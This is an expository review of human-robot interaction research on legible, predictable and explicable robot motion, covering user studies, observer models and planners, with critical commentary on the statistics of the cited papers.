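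The individual scores suggested that the measure was incomplete. At high values of β, people tended either to guess early or to wait until the end. A dot that heads sharply to the right suggests the right-hand goal, and anyone who stopped the video at that point never saw how odd the rest of the path was.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people in which every viewer saw the first half of a trajectory instead of choosing when to stop it. The trajectory was either the predictable one or one with β set to 40 or 320. Viewers then guessed the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither goal. The analysis counted confidence in a wrong guess as negative.

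Confidence differed across the three trajectories (F(2, 84) = 3.64, p = 0.03) and was highest at 40. The drop between 40 and 320 was moderate (t(57) = 2.43). Both papers print p = 0.45 for this comparison, which must be a misprint, since that test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. People believed more strongly at 320 that the robot was heading for neither goal, and this difference was much larger (t(57) = 5.7). So too much exaggeration most clearly affected whether people still thought the robot was pursuing either goal, and the observer model can't represent the possibility that it is pursuing neither.

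Goyal and colleagues cite a study by Pacchierotti and colleagues of robots passing people in hallways. Robots that passed too close intruded on people's personal space, while very wide detours looked inefficient. The study suggests that people notice excessive detours outside online videos too, though it did not measure goal inference.

The experiments don't give a value of β that other robots could use. Cost depends on the size of the scene, the duration of the movement and the units, so 40 applies only to this scene with a dot and two goals. The follow-up compared only 40 and 320, so we don't know where between them confidence begins to fall. Still, scores were flat above 40, and if a moderate detour prompts an early guess about as well as a huge one, the moderate one is the better choice because it has a lower cost and is less likely to make people doubt what the robot is doing. Dragan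 and Srinivasa suggest learning β from the individual user, or setting it according to how ambiguous the predictable trajectory is in the scene.

Dragan describes the trust region as a rough substitute for including the unknown-model hypothesis in the calculation. A prefix can't have a higher cost than the complete trajectory, so capping the total cost also limits how implausible the motion can look at any point. The limit is loose, however, because a single early swerve can use up all of the permitted cost. A viewer who sees only that swerve may already doubt that either bottle is the robot's goal, while the modelled observer is just as sure as before that one of them is.

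## What experiments with people found

The experiments with the moving dot measured how much exaggeration helps. In their 2013 paper, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had first tested whether people respond differently to legible and predictable movements at all, and whether their response depends on who or what is moving. Dragan and Srinivasa reported the experiment again in 2014 and added effect sizes.

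### Three characters reaching for a goal

The researchers recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk and made videos of three characters: a dot, the robot HERB and a human. Each character moved to the right-hand one of two goals, once along a predictable trajectory and once along a legible one. The researchers slowed the videos to reduce the influence of timing and cropped out the human's head so that viewers couldn't use gaze as a cue.

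To test legibility, some participants each watched a single video, stopped it when they recognised the goal, and named the goal. The scoring was the same as in the dot experiments. The legible trajectories averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 (F(1, 241) = 5.62, p = .019). Guessing at random, at a random moment, would average 2.5, so people recognised the goals of the predictable trajectories quite well too. The type of trajectory explained only about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = .02).

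The effect may have been so small partly because HERB's two reaches had similar modelled legibility scores, so the theory didn't predict a dramatic difference between them. The benefit also looked weaker for the human than for the dot or HERB, but the difference wasn't significant. People who watched the human's exaggerated reach guessed accurately but waited longer before guessing. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that viewers have firm expectations about human movement and lose confidence when a person departs even slightly from those expectations.

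Other participants judged predictability. They saw a character in its starting position, imagined how it would reach the goal and drew the path they expected. They then watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched their expectations. Predictable trajectories scored 0.8 points higher on average (F(1, 310) = 21.88, p < .001), but the effect size was again only .02.

The results behind that average differ greatly between the characters. The dot's results fit the theory. HERB's legible reach matched expectations at least as well as its predictable one. For the human, the conference paper and the journal article both print an adjusted p-value of 0.28 and count the result as a success, but 0.28 is far from significant. It may be a typo for 0.028. If the printed figure is right, only the dot's results support the prediction.

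The drawings help to explain HERB's result. Some people expected a straight reach, while others drew something much like the legible swing. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, they got five different answers, including that it would move one joint at a time. The observer model's cost function didn't match these people's ideas of an efficient reach, which is a problem with that function more than with the distinction between legible and predictable motion.

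### Filling tea orders with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people had to act on their guesses about a robot's goal, rather than just stop a video. Eighteen participants each filled tea orders alongside a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person gathered ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the person had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for before starting.

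Each round had four orders and four cups. For the first order, the robot chose between two cups that stood well apart. For the third, it chose between two that were farther away from it and closer together, which made the reach ambiguous. Participants already knew which cup the robot would choose for the second and fourth orders, because only one cup remained in the pair.

Each participant did one round with each of three kinds of motion: functional, predictable and legible. The researchers balanced the order of the rounds across participants and gave all the movements the same duration. For functional motion, they generated several randomly sampled paths for each reach and used the one with the lowest legibility score, so the results show functional motion near its worst rather than its typical performance.

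The main measure was coordination time, the time from the start of the robot's movement until the person named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. On the ambiguous order, it was 33% lower with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. On the unambiguous order, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the theory predicts when the goals are far apart.

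Total task time fell by less, and the difference between legible and predictable motion was not significant (p = .27). Video recordings showed that some of the gain disappeared because people who had guessed early sometimes hesitated and looked back at the robot to check.

Still, legible motion probably saved some time overall, since 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with it. If the type of motion made no difference, a split that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. The degrees of freedom in the published test, F(2, 51), suggest that it treated the 54 trials as if they came from 54 different people. That would lose the benefit of comparing each person with themselves and could easily hide a small effect.

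Twelve participants preferred the legible robot. They rated it slightly higher than the predictable one on fluency, trust and most other scales, but none of these differences was significant. They felt equally safe with both. Functional motion got lower ratings on every scale. Some people read intentions into its random wandering. One thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another said it "tricked me".

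Dragan and colleagues conclude that legible motion suits tasks where people must coordinate with the robot and its goal is ambiguous. They recommend predictable motion for people who work close to a robot but don't need to coordinate with it. Functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory work where everyone's role is fixed.

### Did people expect the legible motion?

After each round, participants also rated how predictable the robot had been, for instance by judging whether its reach matched what they would have expected given the cup. They tended to rate legible motion higher than predictable motion, even though predictable motion should by definition have scored higher. Across all rounds, ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at .91.

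The researchers' explanation is that people rationalise: when a movement makes their job easier, they come to believe they would have expected the robot to move that way. Some participants called the legible reach "direct" or "efficient". Some wrongly said that the predictable reach had gone towards the other cup at first.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it pools three ratings from each person, one for each kind of motion, and functional motion scored badly on both scales. Those low scores alone would produce a strong correlation, even if people had clearly distinguished legible from predictable motion. The mistaken descriptions are more convincing, because people misremembered what the robot did in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

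The researchers tested the idea in an online follow-up with 16 people who did not have to make tea. Participants first watched a movement from the practice round and thought about how the robot would move in the test situation. They then watched a predictable and a legible reach and chose the one that better matched their expectation. They picked the predictable reach about 70% of the time (p = .0251), so people did seem to tell the two properties apart when they didn't need to infer a goal.

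The paper doesn't state how many choices each person made, but the reported p-value is consistent with a one-sided test in which 22 of 32 choices, two per person, favored the predictable reach. If each of the 16 people had chosen once, 11 choices for the predictable reach would give a one-sided p-value of about .11, and 12 would give .04. A two-sided test on the 32 choices would give .0501, and the evidence is even weaker than that because two choices by the same person are not independent.

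The follow-up also differed in ways other than the need to coordinate. Participants watched videos instead of working beside a robot, and they formed their expectation before they saw the test movements. The robot had moved predictably in the practice round, so they had just seen an example of the style that most of them chose. Rationalisation is a plausible explanation for the tea results, but this experiment doesn't isolate it. A safer conclusion for questionnaire design is that people who have just worked with a robot may not be able to report what they would have expected beforehand.

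### Curved paths against straight ones

Other researchers have found that exaggeration doesn't always help. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, cite two studies in which straight movements conveyed the goal at least as well as curved ones. In their own experiment, exaggeration alone made people's guesses worse.

The claim that straight paths are better comes from *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, by Zhao, Shome and colleagues. In the experiment, 30 people faced a real Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, across a row of 15 coloured cups. The robot reached for one of ten possible cups, always taking eight seconds, while the participant turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was heading for. The response time was the moment the pointer last entered the correct cup's zone.

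Each participant watched 150 reaches of five types:

| Type of reach | Path of the hand | Angle of the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, pointing | Straight line to the cup | Points at the cup throughout |
| Curved, pointing | Exaggerated curve | Points at the cup throughout |
| Overhead | Moves above the cup, then descends | Points down |
| Straight, down | Straight line to the cup | Points down |
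| Shortest | Whatever results from the least change in joint angles | Whatever results |

People recognised the target fastest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup, and second fastest when it followed a curved path. But Zhao and colleagues don't list the difference between the two as significant in any of the three blocks of trials. So the curve gave no detectable advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that straight paths are better.

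The angle of the hand made a clearer difference. The hand follows the same line in both straight types of motion, but people were significantly faster in every block when it pointed at the cup than when it pointed down. A planner based only on the hand's position would not account for this effect.

People generally responded most slowly to reaches that minimised the change in joint angles, because the hand often overshot the cup and came back. They got better at reading these reaches with practice but never read them as well as the straight, pointing ones. They watched identical recordings each time, which would make learning easier than with a planner that produces a new path for every reach.

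Zhao and colleagues suggest that curves failed to help because there were so many cups. This agrees with the theory, which also favours a straight path to a goal between two others. The curves in this experiment followed the general idea of exaggeration, without a planner adjusting them to the cups on either side. The result is therefore evidence against exaggerating by default, but not against using a planner that calculates whether exaggeration would help.

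Kebüde and colleagues first studied human movement by having 14 people reach for one of two bottles standing 5 cm apart. Some reached first with nobody watching and then for an observer, while others did the reverse. When someone was watching, they had to make their choice as clear as they could through the motion alone. These reaches took 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and people opened their hand to its widest earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for instance taking the nearer bottle from the side and the farther one from above. Few of them visibly exaggerated the path, unlike the leaders in the grasping experiment by Sacheli and colleagues.

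The researchers then gave a simulated robot arm every combination of four cues: a longer duration, an earlier hand opening, an exaggerated path and a change of grip. Thirty people watched 96 videos and stopped each one when they were sure of the target. The score was the fraction of the video played by then, with wrong guesses counting as 1, so lower was better. Reaches with no cues averaged 0.53. Exaggeration alone raised the score to 0.63, while all four cues together lowered it to 0.44. Exaggeration significantly worsened the score in every combination without the change of grip.

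The viewpoint probably explains much of this result. People watched on a flat screen, from a fixed camera opposite the robot, and in one of the three layouts one object stood directly behind the other. A movement that clearly separates two goals when seen from above may separate them poorly from that angle. The exaggerated path was also based on one participant's movements and, like Zhao's curve, was not generated by a legibility planner.

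The results also depend on whether recognition is measured in seconds or as a share of the movement. If a viewer recognises the goal three seconds into a six-second curved reach and 2.8 seconds into a four-second straight one, the curve reveals the goal after a smaller share of the movement (50% against 70%) but 0.2 seconds later. Kebüde and colleagues measured the share, which may overstate the benefit of a longer duration as a cue, since a slower video gives people more time to think before the same fraction has played. The tea experiment avoided this problem by giving all the reaches the same duration. A robot already at its speed limit can't cover a longer route in the same time, so the extra travel time offsets part of the gain in clarity.

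Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, compared several ways of generating motion in a series of experiments and found that none was best overall. The ranking depended on the arm's design and on how they measured success. According to Kebüde and colleagues' summary, simpler movements could be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

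The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Exaggerated motion helped people infer the robot's goal when there were two nearby goals, the viewer could see the gap between them, and a planner had fitted the path to the scene. It didn't help, or made the goal harder to infer, when there were goals on both sides or the viewing angle hid the gap.

### Catching a robot's mistakes

If legible motion shows people the robot's goal early, it should also help them notice sooner when that goal is wrong. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people supervising a robot arm. The arm's task was to place coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and the supervisor could grab the arm at any moment and push it somewhere else. Each person oversaw 64 placements and believed the robot was learning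 from their corrections, although the researchers had fixed its movements in advance.

Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of placements for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Within each half, its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately illegible, which made six groups of ten people. When its motion was deliberately illegible, the robot first headed towards holes it wasn't going to use.

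Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting, and it didn't lead them to intervene sooner. In the high-competence groups, the average correction came after 13.6 seconds with legible motion and 13.5 seconds with predictable motion.

With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Legible motion also had little chance to help in this task. In half of the planned failures, the robot was heading for a spot near the right hole, and a wide swing early on can't reveal a small miss at the end. Supervisors mostly waited anyway, and in the groups with predictable or legible motion, the robot had covered at least 84% of its path on average before anyone touched it.

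The robot's competence did affect when people stepped in. Wang and colleagues report that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. They had expected the opposite, that people would trust a competent robot and so overlook more of its mistakes, and would interfere needlessly with an incompetent one.

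The published figures don't support this reading, because they are inconsistent with each other. The paper gives the share of failures that people missed, the share of successes that they corrected unnecessarily, and the share of uncorrected placements that were failures. The last of these follows approximately from the other two and the robot's success rate:

| Group, as labelled | Failures missed | Successes corrected | Failures among uncorrected placements, as printed | The same, calculated | Calculated with the labels swapped |
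|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High competence (75% success) | 2.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Low competence (25% success) | 11.3% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 26% | 3.7% |

The printed shares are far from the calculated ones, but close to them if the labels "competent" and "incompetent" are swapped. The simplest explanation is that the two robots were mixed up in the analysis. In that case, people overlooked more mistakes by the competent robot and corrected the incompetent one too readily, as the researchers had expected. The same mix-up could affect the finding that people corrected the competent robot earlier. Neither version is a sound basis for designing a robot until someone has checked the data.

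*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, by three of the same researchers, repeats the claim about competence but mainly studies what a robot can learn from when a person intervenes. It uses data from 120 participants, including 3,585 corrections. The researchers trained a model to predict whether and when a person would intervene, using seven features of the robot's motion, then removed the features one at a time to see which mattered.

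The model's predictions of people's corrections got worse at most stages of the movement when the path's efficiency was left out. Leaving out how directly the robot was heading for the correct goal also made them worse, especially for corrections before the last tenth of the path. Including distance from the goal didn't help, and the predictions were often better without it. The researchers don't single out the legibility score as an important feature. People seem to intervene when a movement stops looking like an efficient way to do the job, as one would expect from the principle of rational action.

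Timing also helped the robot work out where the person wanted the arm to go. One method used only where the person grabbed the gripper and the direction of the first push. Adding the time of the intervention made its estimates more accurate for corrections in the first 90% of the movement. It made them less accurate when the latest corrections were included, since by then the gripper was usually near the goal and its position was enough. Timing didn't improve estimates made after the person had let go, because people tended to release the gripper very close to where they wanted it.

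### When motion is the wrong channel

A robot can also announce what it is about to do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared several ways of doing this with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They showed 210 people short videos of the robot turning, setting off, passing a pedestrian or meeting one at a crosswalk. Each person watched ten, chose what the robot would do next from six options, and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

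Within each scenario, the robot's path stayed the same and only the signal changed. The "body language" consisted of postures and gestures, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way. The other signals were lights, a written message and a spoken one.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body language | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | not stated |
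| Speech | 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | 88% | above 5.5 |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance at choosing among the six options. Body language tripled their accuracy, but people who saw it felt less confident than those who saw no signal. Combining signals that agreed did not make predictions more accurate than speech or text alone, though two explicit signals together produced the highest confidence, about 6.1. The differences in trust were not significant.

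The researchers also made signals contradict each other, for example by showing "turning right" while the robot leaned left. People's confidence fell more when body language contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals disagreed. Neither kind of conflict reduced confidence below its level when the robot gave no signal. Cohen and colleagues take this to mean that conflicting signals are less harmful than they had feared. But this confidence could also be a hazard, since a person who receives two incompatible messages ought to be less sure than someone who receives none.

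The comparison favours words. The written message almost repeated one of the answer options, and the researchers had enlarged the display in the videos. Nobody had optimised the postures for legibility, and the experiment didn't test an exaggerated path. Words would probably still have won a fairer comparison, but by an unknown margin.

*Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration* (2021) compared several signals on a robot working beside a person. A ring of LEDs near the robot's hand was the most noticeable signal and the least likely to be confused with others. People also rated some motion signals highly, but a motion signal can be hard to distinguish from movement the robot would have made anyway.

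Motion is a poor way to communicate anything other than a destination. A detour can show which of two bottles a robot is reaching for, but it can't explain that the gripper has jammed or that the robot will wait for four seconds. Motion is also unsuitable when the goal lies between other possible goals, when there is no room to swing wide, or when the observer is looking elsewhere or sees the scene from an angle that hides the detour. In these cases the robot needs a light, a sound or a few words.

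Cohen and colleagues point out that words can fail because people may not speak the language, hear the message over the noise or stand where they can read the display. Movement needs no extra hardware, and people will interpret it whether or not the designer meant it to convey anything. *But where are you going* goes further and argues in its subtitle that motion matters most for mobile robots among people in the real world. It cites earlier findings that people prefer predictable robots and perform better when working near them. For someone who only wants to get past, knowing where the robot will be in two seconds is more useful than knowing where it will end up, so even a robot that announces its destination should move predictably.

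## Fitting the motion to the people who watch it

A robot can move predictably only if it knows how the people around it expect it to move. In the planners described so far, the designer supplies the cost function and so has to guess what observers will find efficient. The reasons behind the five different reaches that people imagined for HERB show how hard that guess is. Two people told Dragan that the hand would come in from the right because of the other object on the table. One thought the hand was big enough to knock that object over, and the other thought a robot would be more careful than a human. The person who expected HERB to move one joint at a time thought the arm was too inflexible for a direct reach. The fourth expected HERB to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object for support.

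All five answers fit the principle of rational action. These people expected HERB to act sensibly, but they disagreed about what its body could do, so no single cost function would have matched all their expectations. Either the robot has to learn what a particular person expects, or the person has to learn how the robot moves.

### Teaching the robot, or teaching the person

When the motion is simple enough, a robot can work out a person's cost function from demonstrations, much as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi routes. An arm with many joints has too many possible trajectories for this. Dragan instead proposes adapting a demonstrated trajectory to each new start and goal, changing it as little as possible. Which change is smallest depends on how the robot measures the difference between two trajectories. If the user also demonstrates the movement with other starts and goals, the robot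 can learn a measure that explains how the user adapted it.

In simulations with noisy demonstrations, the error stopped falling after about eight examples. Dragan then used nine expert demonstrations in which HERB's arm pointed at places on a board, with up to six for training and three for testing. The learned measure reproduced the test movements significantly better overall than the default, although it did worse on one of the three. This showed that the robot could learn one expert's style, but no observer judged whether the result matched their expectations. The method also requires people to give demonstrations, which a robot in a restaurant can't ask of every customer.

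*Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) reversed the roles and had people learn from the robot. In the first experiment, 25 people recruited online tried to learn how HERB moved by watching videos of it reaching for a bottle in 13 positions. Before and after this training, they took a test with six situations and never learned which answers were right. For each situation, they imagined the reach, watched three videos, and chose the one that matched their expectation or answered "none".

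Training raised their accuracy from 62% to 77%, compared with 33% for choosing one of the three videos at random. The remaining mistakes were not trivial, because the hand or elbow positions in the three videos differed by at least 20 cm. After training, accuracy was highest, at 84%, in situations that had appeared in the training videos. Accuracy did not improve for new bottle positions at the edges of the range. But the differences in improvement between the types of situation were not statistically significant, so the evidence that people failed to generalise is fairly weak.

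A second experiment used a less natural reach that penalized wrist movement more and shoulder movement less, the reverse of what people do. Accuracy started at 34% and rose only to 48%. When a test included the more natural reach as an alternative, people still chose it slightly more often (48%) than the kind of reach they had just been studying (43%). Showing 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 didn't help. Accuracy was lowest with 29, although Dragan cautions that this drop may be due to chance.

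*Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) suggests that repetition is only the first step. It draws on a theory of classroom learning in which people also need contrast, which here means seeing movements the robot would not make. The tests in the 2014 study included such movements, but nobody told the participants which ones they were. The lack of labelled contrast might therefore explain why extra examples didn't help, though only an experiment with labelled counterexamples could show this.

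Dragan also tested whether familiarisation makes people comfortable near the robot. Sixteen people stood beside HERB, as close as they could while still confident that the arm would not hit them. They stood about 86 cm away at first and 67 cm away after watching it move. By then, five of the eight who had watched the natural motion were too close, as were three of the eight who had watched the less natural one. Dragan suggests that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it discourages too much trust.

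The difference between five and three is too small to support that suggestion. A simpler explanation is that people had learned the arm's reach quite well. On average they stood almost exactly at the minimum safe distance, but if individual estimates scatter around that distance, about half will be too close. Before training, people had kept a larger margin, which protected them from their errors. Anyone who trains people to predict a robot should therefore also teach them to leave extra room.

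### Where the observer is standing

Even if the robot has the right cost function, the observer may not see the movement the robot planned. The standard observer model assumes that the observer always knows the hand's exact position. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, replaced this assumption with a particular point of view. Their planner projects the trajectory and the candidate goals onto a flat image, as a camera at the observer's position would, and calculates the cost there:

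C_view(trajectory) = C(T(trajectory))

T is the projection. The rest of the legibility calculation stays the same.

In the earlier two-bottle calculation, the right-hand bottle had a probability of 0.90 when the hand was 1.1 units to the right of its start a quarter of the way through the reach. An observer sitting directly opposite the robot would get the same result. If the observer moves 60 degrees around the table, the hand's sideways shift and the gap between the bottles both look half as wide, ignoring perspective. The exponent depends on the product of the two, so it falls to a quarter of its earlier value, and the probability drops to 0.63. The hand would have to be 4.4 units to the right to bring the probability back to 0.90. For an observer looking exactly from the side, no sideways detour would help.

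The planner can instead exaggerate in a direction the observer can see. Viewed from the side and slightly above, the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner raises the hand to indicate that bottle. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' example, this reach has the same cost in three dimensions as the sideways one. The raised reach is clearer from the side but less clear to someone who knows the hand's true position.

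Nikolaidis and colleagues report that, in large user studies, motion planned for the observer's viewpoint was significantly more legible than motion planned for an all-seeing observer. Their model treats the observer's view as a flat image, which suits one of their examples, a person operating a robot through a camera. Someone in the same room can also judge depth and move their head, so the model probably exaggerates how much that person would miss.

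The planner also accounts for objects that block the observer's view. While the hand is hidden, changing its path can't affect what the observer believes, so the legibility gradient there is zero. The robot therefore moves more directly behind the obstacle and uses the effort it saves to exaggerate its motion more where the observer can see it.

A service robot has to keep adjusting as people move and turn their heads. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) presents a planner for a robot that delivers orders in a restaurant, where each customer is both an observer and a possible goal. The robot first uses its ordinary planner to predict its path to each customer. It then looks for a path whose direction of travel is similar to that of the predicted path to the right customer and different from those of the others. This comparison includes only the parts of the path within the target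 customer's field of view, which is assumed to be 120 degrees wide, and another term favors paths that stay in view. The planned path therefore shifts if the customer looks the other way.

Comparing directions is quick, but adding up the penalties for similarity can favour the wrong direction. Suppose the intended customer sits between two others who are equally far away, one 30 degrees to each side. The similarity term alone then scores best when the robot drives directly away from all three, and only the ordinary planning costs keep it on course. Dragan and Srinivasa's score favours the straight path here.

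Amirian and colleagues evaluated the planner with videos of a simulated restaurant, showing the views of the target customer and another customer. The second view matters because, as they note, an earlier restaurant study found that fitting the robot's path to one person helped that person infer its goal but could make this harder for others.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* deals with several observers at once. Each observer has a region they can see and a weight between −1 and 1, positive if the robot should reveal its goal to them and negative if it should hide it. The planner adds up the weighted scores, counting only what each observer can see.

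In one test, a single friendly observer could see only part of the area. A path planned for an observer who could see everything scored 0.333 for legibility because it curved away from the visible region. A straight path scored 0.440, and the new planner's path scored 0.452, only slightly higher. Most of the new planner's improvement over the first path therefore came from staying in view.

When the robot could pass through a friendly observer's region and avoid an unfriendly one's, the friendly observer's score rose from 0.438 to 0.540. But when the friendly observer's region was entirely inside the unfriendly one's, the friendly observer's score fell from 0.431 to 0.390, even though the unfriendly observer had only a quarter of the weight. The robot couldn't signal its intent to the friendly observer without the unfriendly one seeing the same motion. All these scores come from the formula,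 with no human observers, and the planner is given exact information about what each observer can see.

### Learned observer models and planners

The methods above rely on hand-written formulas. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes learning the observer model from data instead. Its neural network takes a point on the trajectory and its position relative to a candidate goal, and returns a number for how strongly that point suggests the goal. The system adds these numbers along the trajectory to score each goal, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the network handles one goal at a time, the same model can be used when the number or positions of the goals change.

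The natural way to train the network would be to show people trajectories, record how often they choose each goal, and have the network match those frequencies. In their experiments, however, Wallkötter and colleagues took the labels from existing formulas, including Dragan's score and the viewpoint-based one. They generated random movements of a simulated arm reaching for cubes and compared SLOT-V with T-REX, a method that learns from pairs of trajectories ranked by legibility. SLOT-V imitated the formulas closely, worked with new arrangements of cubes, and learned better models than T-REX from less data. This shows that the network is flexible enough to replace the formulas, but a network trained on a formula also reproduces that formula's mistakes about people.

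Later work has concentrated on generating the motion. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic trajectory by removing the noise in small steps. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* uses two models. The first takes the start, the goal, a map of how strongly each position suggests that goal, and a setting from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible), and produces a path that fits them. The second turns that path into robot actions.

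The first model learned from computer-generated curves that the researchers had ranked with a formula. The formula compares how close the hand is to each goal but leaves out where the hand started, so it favours a nearby goal even before the robot moves. The setting of 0, which is meant to be "predictable", corresponds to the middle of the legibility ranking, and a curve that ranks there isn't necessarily the one people expect.

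The task was to reach one of two blocks, in a flat simulation and with a simulated arm. One measure of success was the squared distance from the wrong block, summed over the movement with more weight on early moments. When the arm reached for the red block, an ordinary diffusion model scored 3.05, an earlier system called Legibility Diffuser 3.85, and the new system 3.88. All three always reached the block. The new system matched the earlier one at maximum legibility and added the adjustable setting. No people judged the motion, and a robot could also score well on the distance measure by swinging much too far from the wrong block.

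The system by Jacquet Crétides and colleagues chooses the style automatically, using the ellipse described earlier to check for a confusable goal. The researchers first train a diffusion model on 200 generated demonstrations per task. They then freeze it and train two small networks to steer it, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The table gives the results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two objects.

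| System | Separation from wrong goal, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Combined score, ambiguous scenes | Combined score, clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser, reconstructed | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Style-conditioned system | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

In ambiguous scenes, the new system gives up some separation for a much shorter path. Its main advantage is in clear scenes, where it stops exaggerating. But the combined score gives more weight to separation when the goals are close and to efficiency when they are far apart, which is almost exactly the switch the researchers built into the system. The results therefore show little more than that the switch works.

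The system also ran on a real arm, where it took five seconds on average to generate a trajectory. That delay could easily cancel out the time a person saves by recognising the goal early, unless the robot can plan its next movement while doing something else.

### Showing users what the robot thinks they want

In shared autonomy, the robot pursues the user's goal instead of its own. Someone with a motor impairment might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers what they want and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup are close together, the user can't tell from a direct movement which one the robot has inferred. They may keep steering when they could let go, or notice too late that the robot has inferred the wrong object.

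*Legible Shared Autonomy* has the robot convey its belief about the user's goal. At each step it considers several directions of movement and picks the one with the best combination of progress and clarity, using the likelihood ratio described earlier. The system then blends the robot's action with the user's:

executed action = β × user's action + (1 − β) × robot's action

The user's share, β, starts at 0.6. It falls only when the robot gives its inferred goal a probability above 0.6 and the arm is fairly close to that goal, and it can't go below 0.2. For example, if the robot is 90% confident and almost at the goal, the user's share is 0.3. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

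The robot is also supposed to convey its confidence this way, by steering more firmly when it is surer. But the signal is ambiguous, because weak assistance can mean either that the robot is unsure or that the goal is still far away.

In a computer simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two goals that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each trial, the system paused and participants said whether they thought the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred. The researchers compared ordinary assistance with two levels of legibility.

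| | Ordinary | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people were barely better than chance at identifying the goal the robot had inferred. Medium legibility solved most of this problem. The higher level made the robot seem more intuitive but did not improve collaboration, and some people found it too assertive.

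A second study had 15 people steer a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance raised the average intuitiveness rating from 5.08 to 8.25 and reduced joystick effort by 27%, but movements took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). For someone who finds the joystick tiring, the reduced effort could well be worth the extra time. For safety reasons, the researchers didn't pause the real arm to ask participants which goal it had inferred, so only the simulation directly tested whether people could tell.

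Neither study tested whether people could read the robot's confidence. The rule for sharing control was the same in every condition, so the improvements came from the legible movements. The researchers also did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion would make the mistake easier to see, but the user would have less control to correct it. If the user's share of control were 0.2, a full push on the joystick in the right direction would count for a quarter as much as an equally strong push by the robot in the wrong direction.

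## From arm movements to sequences of actions

Reaching for a bottle is one continuous movement, but most tasks are a series of actions. To make a salad, a robot might fetch a knife, wash vegetables and slice them. Someone sharing the kitchen may want to know what the robot is making, which vegetable it will pick up next, or whether it has gone wrong.

For an arm movement, a designer can often assume that people expect something close to the shortest path. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, point out that tasks have no such default, because people have very different ideas about how to do a job. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that has to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds or switch off the lights, but the plan that takes the least effort may be to stand in front of the window.

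Even when everyone agrees about the costs, many plans may be equally good. If the robot has three vegetables to slice and the order doesn't matter, there are six possible orders. An observer who knows exactly what the robot is making still has only a one-in-six chance of guessing the whole sequence.

### Telling the properties apart

Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed the terms researchers use for plans and sorted them by what the observer is unsure about. A legible plan still narrows down the possible goals. Explicability is how closely a plan matches what the observer expects when the goal is known. In task planning, predictability usually means how sure the observer is of the rest of the plan after seeing its beginning.

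This sense of "predictable" differs from Dragan's. She calls motion predictable when it matches what an informed observer expects, which is closer to what task planners call explicable. The term t-predictability, where t is the number of actions the observer has seen, avoids the confusion.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that moves between the cells of a grid and can't go backwards. In one grid with three possible goals, a legible plan reveals its goal with the first action, while another plan begins with steps consistent with all three.

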